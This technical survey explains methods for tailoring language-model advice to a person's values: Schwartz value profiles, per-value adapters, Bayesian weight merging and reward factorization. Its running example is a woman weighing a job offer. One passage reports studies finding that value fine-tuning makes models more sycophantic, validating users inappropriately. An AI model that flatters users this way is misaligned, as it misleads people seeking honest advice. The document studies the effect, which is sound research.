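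PFT has no way to choose which side goes into the prompt. The model advises the woman to stay if her three past choices are all cautious and to go if they are all bold. If they are mixed, they contain the same conflict she brought to the model. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate test of mixed histories, and they don't test the method on records from real people. She could still make good use of the model by asking twice, once as a cautious person and once as a bold one, and comparing the answers. She would get a better case for the start-up than the untrained model would have written, but she would still have to decide for herself.

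## How can a person's stated value profile decide which values a response follows?

Preference-paired fine-tuning produces a model that can argue for either side, but someone still has to specify which side. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a questionnaire for this. The person states her values once, in general terms, and a rule uses her answers to pick two values for each response to follow. The woman with the job offer wouldn't have to mark any comparisons, but the rule can leave out the value she is asking about.

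### Nineteen values and 57 questions

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz et al., 2012) divides Schwartz's circle of ten values into 19 narrower ones and reports evidence for the division from 6,059 people in ten countries.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (caring, dependability); universalism (tolerance, concern, nature) |
| Conservation | Conformity (to rules, to other people); tradition; security (personal, societal) |
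| Self-enhancement | Achievement; power (over people, over resources) |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (of thought, of action); stimulation |
| On a border | Humility; face, meaning one's public image; hedonism |

Self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement, and conservation lies opposite openness to change. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) explains that neighbouring values blend into each other, so dividing them into 19 is a matter of convenience. He also separates values with a personal focus, such as achievement and stimulation, from those with a social focus, such as benevolence and tradition.

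The questionnaire has 57 one-sentence descriptions of people, three for each value. One of Schwartz's examples for hedonism is "It is important to her to have a good time". Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 to 6, and most finish in four to eight minutes.

Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so researchers usually centre the scores. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of value extraction from casual conversations, spells out the formula:

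$$u_v = \bar a_v - \bar a,$$

where $\bar a_v$ is the average of a person's three answers about value $v$ and $\bar a$ is the average of all 57. If the woman's answers about achievement average 5.0 and all her answers average 4.2, her achievement score is 0.8. A positive score means that a value matters more to her than her values do on average. The 19 scores add up to zero, so everyone has some negative ones. A hedonism score of −0.6 would still correspond to an average answer of about 3.6, slightly above the middle of the scale.

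Schwartz favours relative scores because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. These scores come from centring, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* notes that centring has critics. It discards how highly a person rates values overall, so someone who rates all 57 descriptions 6 gets the same flat profile as someone who rates them all 2, though the first may feel torn by almost every decision and the second may not much care.

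The scores are also rough because each is based on only three answers. Reliability measures how well the answers about one value agree, with a maximum of 1. Across the 19 values, it averages 0.72 and ranges from 0.48 to 0.84.

### Comparisons for one value at a time

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also needed examples of responses that express each value. They had GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini write up to 12 first-person scenarios for each of 132 pairs of values from different groups. Each scenario ends with a broad request for advice and comes with two short answers, one for each value. They told the models to present two sides that people with different priorities could reasonably find compelling.

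The 19 values form 171 pairs. Exactly 132 of them cross a group boundary if humility counts as self-transcendence, face as conservation and hedonism as self-enhancement. The data therefore probably cover every cross-group pair, including achievement and personal security. They would also include pairs of closely related values, such as hedonism and stimulation, for which the theory predicts little conflict.

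Three language models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini) then checked whether each scenario was a real request for advice, whether its sides conflicted, and whether the wording favoured one side. They also labelled each side with one primary value and up to four secondary ones. Poole and Jahanbakhsh dropped a scenario if either side failed to express its intended value clearly, and settled the remaining labels by majority vote. This left 1,501 scenarios.

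One of the scenarios resembles the woman's dilemma. A photographer or writer (which one is unspecified) has been offered a funded six-month residency to document street vendors. Leaving would disrupt medicine deliveries to three older neighbours and night feeds for a sister's newborn twins.

To train an adapter for one value, the researchers collected the scenarios in which exactly one side strongly expressed that value. They used that side as the chosen response and the other as the rejected one. This gave about 137 comparisons per value, from roughly five-sixths of the scenarios. In an early attempt, the adapters learned to give very short answers that ignored the trade-off, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand both sides into full advice before the DPO training. They trained 19 rank-16 adapters, all for the same frozen model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

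Each value's adapter has its own weights, so contradictory preference labels don't cancel each other out as they do in ordinary preference training. For example, in a scenario that sets achievement against security, "go" is the chosen response for the achievement adapter and the rejected one for the security adapter.

None of these comparisons comes from a person's own choices. Language models label the responses by judging which value each one expresses, and only the questionnaire provides information about the user's priorities.

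### Choosing two values for each response

When a request arrives, a language model rates how relevant each of the 19 values is to it: 0 for irrelevant, 0.5 for partly relevant and 1 for central. The rule multiplies this relevance $r_v$ by the person's profile score and keeps the two highest results:

$$s_v = u_v \, r_v, \qquad T = \text{Top2}_v(s_v).$$

If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual question, the model answers as usual. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used at most two values because steering a model's internal states towards more than two weakened the effect of each and made the text less coherent.

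Suppose the woman mentions her salary and the chance to lead a team in her request, and adds that she would lose her free evenings and her colleagues would have to cover for her. Her scores might look like this.

| Value | Profile score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Security (personal) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hedonism | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

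The rule selects achievement and benevolence but not security, even though she values security more than average and the request is largely about it. The prompt also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores as lower priorities, so it shows that her free evenings matter less but leaves out that she values security.

A small change in her answers could bring security back. If she lowered one of her three answers about caring by one point, her caring score would fall from 1.2 to about 0.9. The product would then be 0.44, and security would take second place with 0.52. The relevance ratings are even coarser, since they can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

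Leaving a value out can also change which answer has more support. If we count each positive product as support for the answer its value favours, achievement gives "go" 0.8, while security and her concern for her colleagues together give "stay" 1.1. With only the top two values, "go" leads by 0.8 to 0.6. The method doesn't add up the products this way, but doing so illustrates how much the cut-off can matter.

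The rule also doesn't remove the conflict, because achievement and benevolence are opposed. The woman asked about security and ambition, but the model now has to choose between ambition and loyalty to her colleagues. The prompt lists both as things she strongly values, without their scores, and instructs the model to recommend one direction. The profile therefore narrows the choice but leaves the model to decide which of the two values the response follows.

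A profile does more to decide the response when both selected values favour the same answer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh show responses to the residency scenario for a user who cares most about achievement, self-direction and power over resources. The rule selects achievement and self-direction, which both favour going. Every version that used the profile recommended the residency, while the model without value information recommended staying at home.

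The researchers say that they aim to match the values in a response to the person's profile, not to predict her decision. Using the match to settle her conflict would assume that her general priorities also hold in this case. Schwartz warns that a person's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones, and suggests changing the questionnaire's instructions to measure values in one context, such as work. If the woman answered once as an employee and once as a family member, she might get two profiles that select different values. The classifier also gives everyone the same relevance ratings, although another person might read the same offer as mainly a question of self-direction.

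### How far the responses followed the profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method with real profiles from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans. They chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each top-ranked value, and paired each with 132 scenarios held out of training. A language model rated how strongly every response expressed each value. The main measure is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's profile, counting only the values relevant to the scenario. It equals 1 if the response emphasises the values in the same order as the person ranks them, and averages around 0 if the orders are unrelated. A separate LLM judge scored logical quality from 1 to 5.

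| Method | Rank correlation | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Adapters and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

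Activation steering adds a fixed direction for each selected value to the model's internal states as it generates text. The two combined methods use the prompt with two selected values.

Demographic details gave the model almost no information about what a person valued. The correlation was 0.08 higher with the selected values than with the full profile, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that focus helps more than additional information. But their ablation suggests that most of this advantage may come from telling the model which values to play down. When they removed the list of lower priorities, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295 on a smaller set of responses, about the same as with the full profile.

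The adapters alone did no better than the prompt, which requires no training. The two together did much better than either, but this gain depended on the model. On Qwen3-8B, the prompt alone reached 0.541, the adapters alone 0.249, and both together 0.593. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Qwen follows instructions more readily, which leaves less for the adapters to add. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights they couldn't change, scored 0.064 without personalisation, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with two selected values. For a model that follows instructions well, the selection rule may help more than the training.

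The same classifier selects both the values a response should target and the values that count towards its score. The correlation therefore partly measures whether the model followed the rule. If the classifier wrongly rated security as irrelevant to the woman's request, a response that ignored security would not be scored lower for it.

As responses matched the profile more closely, their logical quality fell, from 4.00 to 3.41 for the best method. On Qwen, steering combined with the prompt scored 2.74, below the "adequate" level in the scoring guide. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute part of the decline to the judge's bias against certain values. With the prompt alone, responses scored 3.68 when they served two personal values and 3.86 when they served two social values. The judge's bias could explain this gap, but the arguments for personal values could also be weaker, since the model has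 had less training in defending self-interested advice.

### What human readers noticed

Fifty-two people rated the logic of 299 responses, using the same guide as the judge.

| Method | Human readers | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| Adapters and prompt | 3.88 | 3.41 |

The readers and the judge ranked the methods in the same order, but the readers' ratings fell by 0.22 points and the judge's by 0.56. This supports the view that the judge was too harsh on the adapters. But individual ratings were very noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was only 0.10 between two readers and 0.21 between a reader and the judge. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stress that the second figure is about twice the first, but both are low.

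A second study tested whether readers could see the selected values in the text. Fifty-one people each read ten responses, five without personalisation and five with the two-value prompt, and rated the emphasis on several values from 1 to 6. The prompt raised their ratings of the selected values slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62 (p = 0.031), and left other values almost unchanged. Most of the emphasis was already there without the prompt because the selected values are relevant to the request, so any sensible answer will discuss them. Ratings from the model that produced the main results correlated moderately with the readers' ratings (0.48).

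This study didn't include the adapters, so only the language model's ratings show that the adapters change the expressed values. Neither study asked people whether advice matched to their own profile was more useful. Participants filled in the questionnaire, but they had instructions to set their own values aside when rating the responses.

### Whose values come through

The best method did not work equally well for everyone. The table gives the rank correlation for people with different top values.

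| Person's top value | No personalisation | Adapters and prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over people | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Power over resources | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Personal security | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Caring | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Protecting nature | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, as the hardest to steer towards, and suggest that chatbots are prosocial and cautious by default. For power, this description fits the final score but not the gain. The model moved further for people who prize power than for those who prize caring, but it started from a worse match. The description fits achievement better, because both the gain and the final score were low.

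Personal security is a cautious value, yet people who put it first had one of the three poorest matches among the 19 groups, along with people who put power over people or achievement first. Two of these three are the values in the woman's original dilemma, so her match might be weaker than the average of 0.522.

### Adding two adapters together

Poole and Jahanbakhsh keep the contradictory labels separate during training, but when the model answers, they combine the two selected adapters by adding their corrections to the same weights. They warn that the corrections for conflicting values could partly cancel each other, though they do not test this.

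The risk is greatest for a pair like the woman's. Where achievement and caring conflicted in the training data, the achievement adapter learned to prefer the response that the caring adapter learned to reject. If one adapter multiplies the odds of "go" over "stay" by five, the other divides them by five, and the effects combine by multiplication, the odds return to those of the untrained model, just as an even split in ordinary DPO leaves them unchanged.

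Research on the internals of language models makes it plausible that opposed values partly cancel when combined. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracted an internal direction for each of Schwartz's ten original values. When reduced to two dimensions, these directions formed clusters that matched his groups. If opposed values have roughly opposite directions, adding two of them leaves less of each. *Steering Geometry* (2026) tests the same idea by checking whether steering towards one value strengthens its neighbours and weakens its opposites.

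But the result may be lopsided instead of neutral. When *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steered models towards two opposed values at once, they tended to favour one over the other. Weighting each adapter might help, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest for future work. At present, the woman's products of 0.8 and 0.6 only determine which adapters to load.

### What training on one value does to others

An adapter trained on achievement may also change behaviour unrelated to Schwartz's circle. The largest study of such side effects is *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). It applied DPO separately to 49 values, with 4,000 comparisons per value, on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The values come from Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot and are about how an assistant should behave, such as giving honest feedback on creative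 work or respecting a user's choices.

The comparisons came from six public datasets. A language model judged which response in each pair better followed a given value, and the researchers kept pairs with a clear winner. They assigned each pair to only one value, so no two training sets overlapped.

They then tested each trained model on 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let $a$ be the model's score on a value before training, from 0 to 1, and $a'$ its score afterwards. The effect is

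$$G = \begin{cases} (a' - a)/(1 - a) & \text{if } a' \ge a, \\ (a' - a)/a & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so $G$ is 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 loses a quarter of the original score, so $G$ is −0.25.

Training Qwen3-8B on a value closed 33% of the gap for that value on average. It also shifted each other value by an average of 18%, up or down, which is more than half the intended effect. In the worst case, the model lost 79% of its earlier score on a value.

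Direct competition between values can explain very little of the result. Every test scenario sets two values against each other, so a model that follows one more often must follow the other less often. But each value appears in about 340 scenarios, and any particular rival appears in only five or six of those, so this competition could change a score by less than 2 percentage points. The average change was 10 points. A more likely cause is that the two responses in a comparison differ in more than the labelled value. A response preferred for its honest feedback may also be blunter, longer or less cautious, and DPO trains the model towards all of these differences together.

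Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' written descriptions told them almost nothing about how training on one would affect the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). They then had the base model write responses that followed each value and responses that opposed it, and took the average difference in the model's internal states between the two sets. The similarity between two values' differences predicted the side effects better, with a correlation of 0.45. The maximum for any similarity measure was about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while training on honesty may affect caution differently from the way training on caution affects honesty.

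It may be simpler to measure the side effects once and reuse the measurements. DPO produced very similar patterns of side effects across the four models, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.93. However, all four were trained on the same comparisons, so new data for the same values might produce different patterns. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples produced patterns that matched the DPO results less closely, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.69.

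Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on each of 64 random sets of six values. They tested whether each model would return to its values after a conversation in which it had apparently violated one of them. Models whose six values were more similar to one another, as measured by the models' internal states, returned to them more often (correlation 0.43). Each model learned all six values in one training run, so the result may not apply to two separate adapters, but it is another reason to check whether a model retains an opposed pair, such as achievement and benevolence, as firmly as a compatible one.

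Flattery is the most worrying side effect for someone seeking advice. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on subsets of preference data that expressed particular values. Every value they tried made the models more validating and sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found mixed effects when it used reinforcement learning to emphasise or suppress 20 randomly chosen values. Emphasising "self-expression" made models agree inappropriately more often than suppressing it did, while the reverse was true of "clinical precision". The different training methods may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results, but sycophancy apparently depends on whether the training for a value rewards agreement.

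Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the values and logic of each response, but not whether it flattered the user. So an achievement adapter might give the woman a better case for the start-up, or it might only make the model more likely to praise whichever plan she seems to prefer. A simple test would be to send her request twice, once favouring the start-up and once favouring the other plan, and see whether the advice changes.

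## How can a person's trade-off weights be learned from their choices?

Loading two value adapters at equal strength ignores that one value may matter more to the woman than the other. She could supply the weights herself, but few people know whether security counts for 60% or 70% of a decision. Most would find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights from such choices, using a method called Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM). Her opposite choices would push the model in opposite directions in ordinary DPO, but BPM treats each choice between conflicting answers as a measurement of her trade-off.

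### From choices to a merged model

The developers first train one expert per reward. An expert is an adapter that makes a shared base model score well on a single criterion, and every user draws on the same set. Suppose the set has one expert for security and one for achievement. Fitting a model to the woman then takes five steps:

1. A program scores both responses in each of her comparisons on every reward, after rescaling the rewards to the same average and spread.
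2. It subtracts one response's scores from the other's and divides the differences by the largest of them, ignoring signs. This gives a list of gaps, $d$, between −1 and 1.
3. It assumes that her choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a list of weights, $w$, combines the gaps into one number.
4. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights she might have. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the choices she actually made gives the posterior, which describes the weights that remain plausible.
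5. It takes the average of the weights under the posterior and mixes the experts in those proportions.

In symbols, the choice model and the merged adapter are

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\tau}\right), \qquad \theta = \sum_t \hat w_t\, \theta_t, \qquad \hat w = \mathbb{E}[w \mid \text{choices}].$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to one. The temperature $\tau$ describes how erratic her choices are. At a low temperature she almost always picks the response with the higher weighted total, and at a high one she chooses almost at random. The prior favours no reward over another, so before her first choice the result is an equal mixture of the experts. Each person needs only this calculation and one merge, with no further training.

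The division in the second step discards the size of the gaps. Two fonts for her resignation letter might differ by 0.1 on each of two rewards, in opposite directions, while the two answers about the job offer differ by 3. After the division, both pairs have gaps of 1 and −1. BPM therefore can't distinguish conflict from indifference as Flanigan and Si define them, because their definition depends on how much is at stake.

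### Why conflicting comparisons are informative

The table gives the chance that she prefers the first response when $\tau$ is 0.5, for two possible sets of weights on security and achievement.

| Gaps (security, achievement) | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

In the first row, one response is better on both rewards by the same amount. The weighted gap is 1 whatever her weights are, and she chooses that response with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, so we can't learn anything about her weights from her choice. In the last row, each response is better on one reward, and she is 2.2 times as likely to choose the safer answer under the first set of weights as under the second.

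The middle row shows that a choice can be informative even when both rewards favor the same response, as long as the gaps differ. But it gives little information, because she is only 1.08 times as likely to choose the first response under the first set of weights as under the second. If her true weights are 0.7 and 0.3, one comparison like the one in the last row gives about 26 times as much statistical information about them as one like that in the middle row.

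Comparisons without a conflict still help estimate the temperature. If a person picks the safer answer in 69% of conflicts, their weights could be 0.7 and 0.3 with a temperature of 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.1 with a temperature of 1. Pairs in which one response is better by the same amount on both rewards can distinguish these cases, because the person would choose the better response 88% of the time in the first and 73% in the second. Such pairs also help explain why someone splits their choices evenly when the rewards conflict. Someone torn between security and achievement should still reject an answer that is worse on both, while someone answering carelessly often won't.

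Even well-chosen comparisons leave considerable uncertainty. If the temperature is known and every comparison is a conflict, 15 comparisons would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.14 for a security weight of 0.7. The 95% range would run from about 0.43 to 0.97, so we still couldn't tell whether the person puts security first. With 100 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.05.

Weights are harder to learn when there are more rewards. Shen and colleagues prove that $n$ comparisons can directly constrain at most $n$ independent directions in the space of weights. With 29 rewards there are 28 directions, so after ten comparisons at least 18 are still determined only by the prior. Balanced weights may be especially hard to recover, and people who care about several things equally are also likely to be torn often. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a study of image generation, fitted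 weights to simulated users whose true weights were known. The cosine similarity between fitted and true weights, which is 1 when the proportions match exactly, was 0.99 for one user with concentrated preferences but 0.87 for a user who cared about all five rewards equally.

### Experiments with simulated personas

Shen and colleagues tested BPM on summaries of radiology reports, image captions and short stories. They trained 29, 21 and 16 experts respectively, using open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The rewards measured qualities such as overlap with a reference summary, readability and vivid imagery.

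Simulated personas replaced users, with six for each of the first two tasks and seven for stories. One was an emergency clinician who wants the urgent conclusion first, in as few words as possible. Another was a ward clinician who minds omissions more than length. A larger language model played each persona, first choosing between responses and later judging the finished models on new inputs. BPM received the choices and the reward scores but not the persona descriptions.

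The table shows the percentage of the time that the personas preferred BPM's output to each alternative after 100 comparisons. A value below 50 means the alternative did better.

| Alternative | Summaries | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of the experts | 91.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| Weights that a language model inferred from the persona's description | 59.6 | 72.0 | 58.9 |
| Principles inferred from the choices, as a prompt for the base model | 63.9 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
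| The same prompt for the equal mixture | 74.4 | 48.2 | 44.0 |
| Maximum likelihood weights | 28.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| Weights that can be negative | 24.3 | 15.6 | 33.2 |
| DPO for each persona | 37.9 | 7.9 | 36.1 |

BPM clearly beats the equal mixture, and some gain appeared with as few as ten comparisons. The percentages exclude ties and cases where the judge changed its verdict when the two responses were swapped. If each of these counts as half a win, the scores against the equal mixture fall to 76.5, 71.9 and 58.6. In the second row, weights learned from the personas' choices led to better mixtures than weights a language model inferred from their full descriptions.

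The gap between BPM and prompting was smaller. For prompting, a language model summarised the choices as a list of principles, which then served as a standing instruction. The prompted equal mixture beat BPM on stories and was slightly ahead on captions. With 500 comparisons, BPM did better than both kinds of prompting on all three tasks.

The maximum likelihood method fits the same choice model without a prior, and the personas preferred its output on every task. This is probably because the prior pulls BPM's weights towards equality, while most of these personas have lopsided demands. The prior might do less harm for a person with more balanced priorities. BPM's weights are more stable, however. When the team refitted the summary weights to different samples of 100 choices, the weights changed by an average of 0.47 with BPM and 0.81 with maximum likelihood, out of a maximum of 2. But stability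 alone has limited value, since the weights of an equal mixture never change.

An adapted version of Spectral Souping did best of the methods compared with BPM on summaries and stories. It allows negative weights, which BPM does not. Length was one of the story rewards, and a persona who dislikes long stories would need a negative weight on it.

DPO beat BPM by a wide margin on captions, even with 500 comparisons, when BPM's win rate was 16.0%. By then BPM led on summaries (57.6%) and was level on stories (49.0%). Unlike BPM, DPO requires a separate training run for each persona. The feedback also suited DPO unusually well. The team showed each persona every pair in both orders and kept only the choices that came out the same both times. This filter probably removed many of the close calls, which a person with conflicting values would often produce.

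In another experiment, Shen and colleagues came closer to modelling a person with conflicting values. They defined some story personas by explicit weights on criteria, then blended a literary editor's weights with a commercial fiction editor's in different proportions. As the blend shifted towards the commercial editor, the merged models generally did better with that editor and worse with the literary one. But only the two original editors judged the stories, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone halfway between them would prefer the model fitted to the halfway blend.

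### Coverage and the human test

Because BPM produces a distribution, it can give a range for each weight as well as a single estimate. In simulations, Shen and colleagues drew true weights from the prior and generated choices from the assumed model. The 90% intervals for the weights divided by the temperature contained the true values 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons and 89.2% of the time with 25.

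Intervals from the prior alone, which ignore the choices, had coverage of 89.8% and 89.9% and were slightly narrower than the intervals that used the choices. The results therefore show that the intervals are well calibrated when the assumptions hold, but they don't show that 10 or 25 choices narrow down the weights. When the team fitted a prior twice as concentrated around equal weights, coverage of the weights themselves fell to between 70.6% and 77.1%. The woman's true weights don't come from anyone's prior, so this coverage isn't guaranteed for her.

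The only participant in the human test was an author of the paper, who chose captions under two sets of instructions. One described an editor of picture books for young children, and the other described a magazine editor who likes evocative prose. The author made 100 choices in the first role and 89 in the second, then judged the resulting models' captions for new images without knowing which model had written which.

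| Role | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture book | Equal mixture | 44 | 8 | 48 |
| Magazine | Equal mixture | 84 | 7 | 9 |
| Picture book | Magazine model | 89 | 5 | 6 |
| Magazine | Picture book model | 93 | 3 | 4 |

The two models clearly differ in the intended way. But the author knew the hypothesis and was following instructions, so the test provides little evidence about preferences that a person actually holds. It does show one person making different trade-offs in two roles. The method could handle this because the author's choices were already sorted by role, and it fitted separate weights to each.

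### Two assumptions

Shen and colleagues state two assumptions under which BPM's result would be the best available mixture. The first is that the person has one fixed set of weights and one temperature, and makes each choice independently according to the model above. This rules out cyclic preferences and firm limits. If the woman would refuse any plan that might leave her unable to pay her rent, no weight on security describes her, because in a weighted total, enough achievement could make up for the risk.

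The second assumption is that the weights carry over to the merged model. Let $w^*$ be her true weights and $\pi_\lambda$ the model that mixes the experts in proportions $\lambda$. The assumption is that $\lambda = w^*$ gives the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\lambda}\big[\,w^* \cdot r(x, y)\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the list of rescaled rewards. There is no general reason for this to be true. Mixing two adapters in proportions of 0.7 and 0.3 doesn't guarantee writing that is 70% of the way towards one expert's style.

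The team's own check on captions counts against BPM. For each fit, they used the inferred weights to score the 21 experts, the equal mixture and 20 random mixtures. In 125 of 126 cases, the best of these had a higher weighted reward than BPM's mixture, and it was always a single expert.

Yet the weighted reward was a poor guide to what the personas liked. On summaries, after 100 comparisons, BPM's mixture had a win rate over the equal mixture 53.5 points higher than that of the model the inferred weights ranked highest. An expert that maximises one metric may do so in ways that no reader wants, and mixing could reduce this problem. Training a new model on the weighted reward offered no clear advantage over mixing either. For two radiology personas, the retrained model won 59% and 49% of decided comparisons with the BPM mixture, and both confidence intervals included 50%. Using the weights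 directly therefore seems to work reasonably well, though not for the reason the theory gives.

### Learning the dimensions from other people

BPM needs someone to choose the rewards in advance. If none of them measures what the woman cares about, no weighting will help. Several methods instead learn the dimensions from the choices of many users and then estimate only a new user's weights. They share the formula

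$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x, y),$$

where the functions $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone and the weights $w_u$ belong to user $u$. (In *FaST* (2025), a related method, the weights apply to a set of discovered features, and the user's answers to a questionnaire determine them.)

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, arrange the training data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They look for a few functions that can reproduce the table when weighted differently for each user. They get a first guess from a standard matrix decomposition and refine it using maximum likelihood.

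For a new user, the program chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. Suppose there were two functions, for security and achievement, and in all the woman's comparisons so far, one answer had been better than the other by the same margin on both. The program would next choose a pair in which the two values conflict, with one answer better on security and the other better by the same margin on achievement. In the researchers' tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

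Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same formula and ask what kind of training data it needs. They prove that more comparisons from the same raters can't remove all the error, because the sample of raters may not represent other people. Their bound implies that a fixed budget is better spent on many raters with few comparisons each.

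They also show why the training data must record who made each choice. When they trained a reward model on everyone's choices without that information and then fitted its last layer to a new user, the model did no better than one with no personalisation. Pooling the choices had apparently removed the features on which the raters disagreed. The same could happen with one person's data if training never separates the choices she made for security from those she made for achievement.

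*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents meta reward modeling, a method that learns shared starting weights from many users' choices. For each user, it adjusts the weights to fit a few choices, tests them on the rest, and changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment works better. It gives extra importance to users whose choices it predicts badly, which would include people with inconsistent feedback.

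| Method | Comparisons from a new user | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorization | 5 to 20 | 28 volunteers, 15 comparisons each | Preferred to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time |
| Reward features | 10 to 30 | 500 simulated users | About 70% of choices predicted correctly with 10 comparisons |
| Meta reward modeling | About three conversations, or 50 comparisons | Recorded choices of 1,287 and 40 people | 64.9% and 68.8% predicted correctly, against 64.4% and 67.8% without personalisation |

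The volunteers in the first row provide the best evidence that a few comparisons can help real users, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. But the functions came from simulated users with preferences such as formal or informal and brief or detailed. Each had two of 14 traits, which formed seven opposed pairs. There were 84 different users, exactly the number of two-trait combinations without an opposed pair, so apparently none of them held both sides of a conflict.

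One test of reward features was also simple. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each of 13 features, always with the same strength, so users differed only in which features they liked. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced these users with reward models trained on human preferences. With 50 comparisons, their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

The results on recorded human choices are much weaker. Cai and colleagues report 65.3% on PRISM for a version of their method built on a newer reward model. The version comparable to the baseline scored 64.9%, a gain of half a percentage point. LoRe, a method close to reward factorization that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) also builds on, scored 63.0%, below the model with no personalisation. Shenfeld and colleagues reported large gains on PRISM, with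 personalised responses winning 76.7% of the time after five comparisons, against 61.9% for prompts that the participants wrote themselves. However, simulated users are probably easier to learn from than people, and Shenfeld and colleagues had added choices by language models to the dataset because the original has too little overlap between users. Language models also judged the responses.

Another limitation is that the learned functions represent how the training users differed from one another. If those users disagreed mainly about tone and length, the method could learn that the woman likes brief answers but have no function that separates security from achievement.

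These methods also usually produce a single estimate of the weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises this because a few comparisons can't justify it. BPM keeps a distribution over the weights but merges the experts using only its average, so a woman whose weights are known to be equal would get the same model as one whose weights are unknown.

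### When the trade-off depends on context

All these methods give each user a single set of weights. In the earlier example, the woman chose "stay" 90% of the time in the family context and 20% in the career context. Suppose that "stay" scores higher on security, "go" scores higher by the same margin on achievement, and her temperature is 0.4. Her security weight is then 0.94 in the family context and 0.22 in the career context. If the data contain equal numbers of choices from each context but don't record which context each came from, the best single weight is 0.54. The model then predicts "stay" 55% of the time in both contexts, which is 35 points too low for family and 35 points too high for career.

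More data would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. After 100 such comparisons, the 95% range for the single weight would run from about 0.46 to 0.62 and include neither of the weights she uses. A narrow interval isn't evidence against this error, because it is calculated on the assumption that one set of weights exists. Shen and colleagues prove that when the choice model is wrong, the posterior still converges to the weights that fit best, and that these depend on which comparisons the person saw.

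*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, treats both the relevant criteria and their importance as specific to each prompt and pair of responses. This fits the woman better but loses the other methods' efficiency. If every comparison can have its own weights, 15 past choices can't help predict the next one without some rule that connects them.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) proposes a method for robots that learns a person's lasting preferences separately from how context affects the importance of each feature. For example, a robot can ignore a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. The person's preference for safety over speed stays the same, but the heat makes distance from the stove more important. In a study with 12 participants, people were able to teach the method their own preferences.

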